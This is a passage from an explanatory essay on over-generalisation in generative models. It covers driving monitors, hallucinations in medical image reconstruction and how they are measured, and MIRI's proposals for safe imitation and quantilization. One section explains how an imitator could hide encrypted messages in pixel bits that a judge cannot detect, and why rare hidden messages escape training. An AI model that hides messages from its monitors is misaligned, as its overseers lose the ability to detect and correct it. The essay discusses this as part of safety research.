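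Researchers have also proposed density-based monitors for cars. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) passes camera images through a large pretrained vision model, fits a mixture of Gaussians or a normalizing flow to the resulting features, and treats low likelihood as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. Such a monitor depends on whether the features distinguish unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, because the network had learned nothing that separated dogs from cats. Selecting the most useful features for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

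The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a driving planner that uses several density models and asks an expert driver for help when it is uncertain. The survey also connects monitoring with the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. If those conditions change, developers have to update the domain and the evidence that the system is safe. A monitor's alarms can therefore be useful to the driver and later to the engineers who must decide whether the original safety argument still holds.

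### Outputs that nobody checks

If one in 1,000 of a generator's outputs is implausible, an illustrator who looks at every image loses a few seconds discarding each bad one, but a system that acts on 10,000 outputs without human review acts on about ten bad ones.

An automatic checker can reduce this number. If it catches 90% of the bad outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, about one bad output gets through, and the generator has to replace about 500 good ones. These are the error rates of the detector in the first example, but a false alarm does much less harm here because the generator can draw another sample. The calculation assumes that the checker doesn't share the generator's faults. A density model fitted to the same data may assign high density to the same implausible outputs.

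As with validity limits, confirming a very low error rate requires checking a great many samples, and these must also resemble the cases the system will handle in use.

### Invented and erased detail in scans

Medical scanners take measurements that software turns into an image. Taking fewer measurements shortens an MRI scan or lowers the radiation dose of a CT scan, and a neural network can fill in what is missing with patterns learned from earlier patients' scans.

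In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration define a hallucination as an error, harmful or harmless, that is plausible to the person using the output. They argue that a device with fewer harmful errors can still lead to worse results for patients if doctors can't recognise the errors that remain. Older imaging methods leave streaks or blur that radiologists learn to discount. In one of the paper's examples, a network that enlarged a low-resolution CT scan drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one, and the error was evident only by comparison with the full scan. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces two further cases, an extra fold in a brain and a scan from which the software erased signs of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee.

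This can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels. Healthy tissue has the values (4, 4) and a lesion has (1, 7), so both measure 8. Of 10,000 patients with that measurement, 100 have the lesion. A perfect generative model includes the lesion in 1% of its images, but the measurement can't identify which patients have it. On average, the model shows the lesion in one patient who has it, omits it in the other 99, and adds it in 99 healthy patients. All the images are plausible, and as a collection they match the true distribution, so precision and recall, which compare collections of images, would not detect these errors.

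Checking the reconstruction against the measurements doesn't help in this example, because both images are consistent with a sum of 8. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) found something similar with real brain scans. The researchers added details to MRI images, simulated a faster scan and reconstructed the results with a neural network. The network treated some details as noise and removed them. A consistency check can detect the loss only if the detail leaves a distinguishable trace in the measurements. Some of the altered scans may not be realistic, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in patients' scans.

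Granstedt and colleagues conclude that no processing can recover a diagnostic detail that the scanner didn't measure, and that no existing method fully prevents hallucinations. A better generative model can remove errors caused by over-generalisation, but not those caused by missing measurements.

### Counting the errors

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, also at the FDA, developed a test for small local errors. It needs a full scan of the same patient for comparison:

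1. Divide the restored image and the full scan into matching patches.
2. Separate each patch into coarse and fine detail, and measure the correlation between the two patches at each level.
3. Find the level of detail at which the correlation falls below a threshold, 0.5 for their CT images.
4. Flag the patch if this happens at too coarse a level. The cut-off comes from errors that the researchers had marked in other images.

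They trained two GANs to restore CT images that had been shrunk by a factor of four, and compared them with bicubic enlargement, a standard formula with no learning. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a common measure of average pixel error, and a higher value means less error.

| Method | Test scans | PSNR (decibels) | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | Smooth, like the training scans | 33.85 | 36.8% |
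| First GAN | Smooth | 36.74 | 3.7% |
| Second GAN | Smooth | 39.93 | 4.2% |
| Bicubic | Sharper than the training scans | 32.86 | 39.0% |
| First GAN | Sharper | 33.72 | 6.5% |
| Second GAN | Sharper | 36.05 | 7.5% |

Both GANs made more errors on the unfamiliar, sharper scans. The first averaged 4.2 flagged patches per image on these, compared with 2.4 on the smooth ones. The second had a better PSNR but slightly more flagged patches, although Kc and colleagues say false positives could explain the increase. One error turned fat into air, which is serious because radiologists look for small amounts of air in places where there should be none.

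The test flags lost detail as well as invented detail, so its percentages aren't hallucination rates as Granstedt and colleagues define the term. Bicubic enlargement does so badly because it loses detail, but a radiologist can see that an enlarged image is blurred. All 188 test images came from one patient, who also supplied the five images used for tuning. In a separate experiment on four MRI scans, the test flagged 43 of 196 patches from a neural network and 42 from a conventional method with a hand-written smoothness rule, so the problem isn't limited to learned models.

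Researchers can also test the error measures themselves. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a dataset built from 1,450 MRI slices, with one to three artificial hallucinations in each altered image. The dataset includes their locations, so researchers can check whether a measure detects them.

Reader studies measure how well doctors find disease in the images, which is closer to what matters for patients. The following studies cover deep-learning reconstruction in general, which need not use a generative model, so they are only indirect evidence about over-generalisation.

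*Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* compared a neural network with an older method at three radiation doses. Readers found 83.0% of lesions with either method at the standard dose. With the network, they found 65.2% at the medium dose and 58.9% at the low dose, so it did not recover the lesions lost to the lower dose. The two methods didn't differ significantly at any dose. The network also showed no sign of adding false lesions, as there were 20 at the low dose with it and 24 without it.

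The effect can depend on who reads the images. In *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography*, a network raised trainee radiologists' AUROC for detecting strokes from 0.844 to 0.888 but lowered that of specialists from 0.911 to 0.857. The specialists may have done worse because they had learned to read the older images, but we can't tell from these figures alone.

Other results are favourable. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* compared a network that sharpens images with one that doesn't. All three readers marked fewer false lesions with the sharpened images, and their average score for overall accuracy rose from 0.797 to 0.842. *Maintaining SUV Accuracy in Low-Count PET with PETfectior* (2025) tested a commercial product that cleans up PET scans made with half the usual signal. On one scanner,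 it led to no missed lesions and one false lesion, a bright spot absent from the full-signal scan.

These results don't support a general verdict for or against such software. The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that small, faint lesions can fade even when measures of image noise improve, and recommends testing each system on the diagnostic task.

### Warnings from repeated samples

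A hospital using a reconstruction has no full scan to compare it with, but it can run the generator many times and see where the results disagree. In the two-pixel example, about four of 400 samples from the exact model would show the lesion, which could alert a doctor to the possibility.

*Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a diffusion model that turns a plain CT scan into one that looks as if the patient had received a contrast dye. The model also outlines the channel that blood flows through in the aorta, the body's largest artery. The paper measures errors by comparing this outline with the true one using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

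Five of the six methods generated 400 images for each case by changing the starting noise, the input or the network, then measured how much the pixels varied. Four of the six separated very poor outlines, with a Dice score below 0.65, from the rest with an AUROC above 0.9. The methods performed worse as the researchers raised the score that counted as a success, and they ranked images that were already good poorly. They are therefore weakest at warning of small errors in convincing images, which are also the hardest errors for a doctor to see.

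They then tested the methods on 5,950 slices from 61 patients at hospitals in five countries. Some patients had stents (tubes that hold an artery open), which were absent from the training data. The five sampling methods detected slices with stents with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85, while a detector based on distances between features scored at most 0.44. About a quarter of the slices contained stents, so a larger share of alarms would be false where stents are rarer. The slices with stents came from only 18 patients, and neighbouring slices from the same patient are much alike.

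### Systems that make no serious mistakes

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out research problems for AI systems far more capable than those of the time. The researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. They wanted guarantees that a system would make "zero significant mistakes" after some initial period, because a small mistake by a powerful system could be catastrophic. They considered a guarantee of 95% accuracy insufficient.

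One approach Taylor and colleagues discuss is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only if they all agree. Otherwise it asks a person. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a well-known story about a network trained to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to judge brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness would ask for help when it first saw an American tank in sunshine.

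If there are N hypotheses, one of which is right, and the person always answers correctly, each question eliminates at least one wrong hypothesis. The learner therefore asks at most N − 1 questions and never makes a mistake. But the guarantee fails if no hypothesis is right, and efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. Nobody can list every hypothesis that a large neural network might represent.

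### Imitating a trusted person

Another proposal is to train a system to do what a trusted person would do after some thought. Taylor and colleagues argue that a good imitation should lead to an outcome no worse than if that person had the system's abilities. They acknowledge that imitating an expert may require a detailed model of human psychology and could be harder than learning the expert's task directly.

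Over-generalisation is particularly dangerous in a model that imitates a person, because the model then gives answers that the person never would. Maximum likelihood training barely penalises such answers if they are rare.

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares likelihood-based training with adversarial training, in which a judge tries to tell the imitator's answers from the person's. In one example, the person always solves a Sudoku puzzle. If the imitator can't solve it, the judge can easily find the errors. The failure can't be detected from the likelihood alone. An imitator that guesses each of 51 empty squares at random has an average log loss of about 112 nats per puzzle, but that would be the best possible average loss if the person also filled the squares at random.

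The second example favours likelihood-based training. The person produces photographs of cat drawings, in which the last binary digit of each pixel value is effectively random. The imitator replaces these digits with an encrypted message. Without the key, the judge can't distinguish the message from random digits. Taylor and colleagues note that this holds even if the judge is more intelligent than the imitator. Under likelihood-based training, the imitator gets its best score only by treating every pattern of digits as equally probable, so encoding a message would lower its score.

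Arbital's conclusion that likelihood-based training has no problem with hidden messages holds for an imitator that hides them regularly. But hiding one message per 1,000 pictures would raise the average loss by at most 0.001 nats per picture. Training with both likelihood and a judge's feedback, as Lucas and colleagues did for images, would deal with the Sudoku puzzle and with regular messages, but not with rare messages that the judge can't read.

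In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the same research programme, Taylor left open how much more capable the judge must be than the imitator. Later experience suggests that people are unreliable judges of fluent text. Granstedt and colleagues cite several recent court cases in which legal professionals missed plausible AI errors, and expect health professionals to be vulnerable too.

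Robots trained on human demonstrations provide more direct evidence about imitation. Römer and colleagues report that these robots behave unpredictably in surroundings the demonstrations didn't cover. Small errors also accumulate, as in the text models Huszár described, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Imitation is safest in situations where the training data show what the person would do, so a monitor is most useful outside them.

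Selecting the highest-scoring outputs can make rare errors common. Suppose a system scores an imitator's outputs and acts on one chosen at random from the top 1%. If one output in 1,000 is implausible and those outputs score highest, they make up a tenth of the top 1%, so the system would act on an implausible output about once in ten actions instead of once in 1,000. Taylor calls this selection rule quantilization and proposes it as a safer alternative to always taking the best option. Sampling from the top 1% can multiply the frequency of any error by at most 100, whereas a system that always took the highest-scoring output from a very large sample could act on an implausible one every time.

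### Concepts that exclude strange cases

Taylor and colleagues also want systems to learn "conservative concepts". Suppose developers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept a uselessly tiny screwdriver, which would be cheaper to make. The narrowest possible rule accepts only the 10,000 examples, so the system could never make a new screwdriver. A conservative concept lies between these extremes. Taylor's example in the talk was a system that refuses some good sandwiches but never accepts a toxic one.

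This is a reason to accept some mode dropping in return for less over-generalisation, but not a reason for a system to choose the object with the highest density. Karczewski and colleagues found that the highest-density image can be a cartoon or a blur, so an ordinary sample is usually a better guide to what is normal.

Adversarial training has a different weakness here than in the hidden-message example. The judge may be too sensitive to irrelevant differences. If the system doesn't have the exact shades of paint used on the original screwdrivers, the judge can reject everything it makes.

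Taylor and colleagues suggest reducing objects to their important features and generating new ones that share only those features with the originals. They warn that an autoencoder used to choose the features may itself accept strange objects. Bouman and Heskes later showed that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs far from its training data, which supports this concern. Experiments on handwritten digits by Kégl and colleagues also suggest that it is hard to accept every valid object without accepting invalid ones, because none of their 187 autoencoders accepted every digit and rejected every other symbol.

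### Errors, checks and measures by use

The right test depends on which error does the most harm and on who could stop it:

| Use | Costly error | Who checks | Measure to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches and designs | Whole kinds of idea missing | The artist, who sees every output | Coverage, and distance from the training examples |
| Lossless compression | A real image that the model rates as almost impossible | No one needs to, since decoding restores the original | Bits per dimension on new images |
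| Program code | Code that compiles but does the wrong thing | Automatic tests, then a programmer | Share of programs that pass tests written independently |
| Medical image reconstruction | Lesions invented or erased | A radiologist, usually without a full scan | Missed and false lesions in reader studies, by lesion size |
| Detector for unfamiliar scans | A rare condition missed | A clinician who reviews the alarms | Misses and false alarms at the expected share of unfamiliar scans |
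| Monitor for a robot or car | A failure missed or noticed too late | An operator or an automatic fallback | Missed failures, false alarms per hour and warning time |
| Unattended imitation of a person | A single harmful action | Automatic checks only | An upper limit on harmful actions, measured after any selection of outputs |
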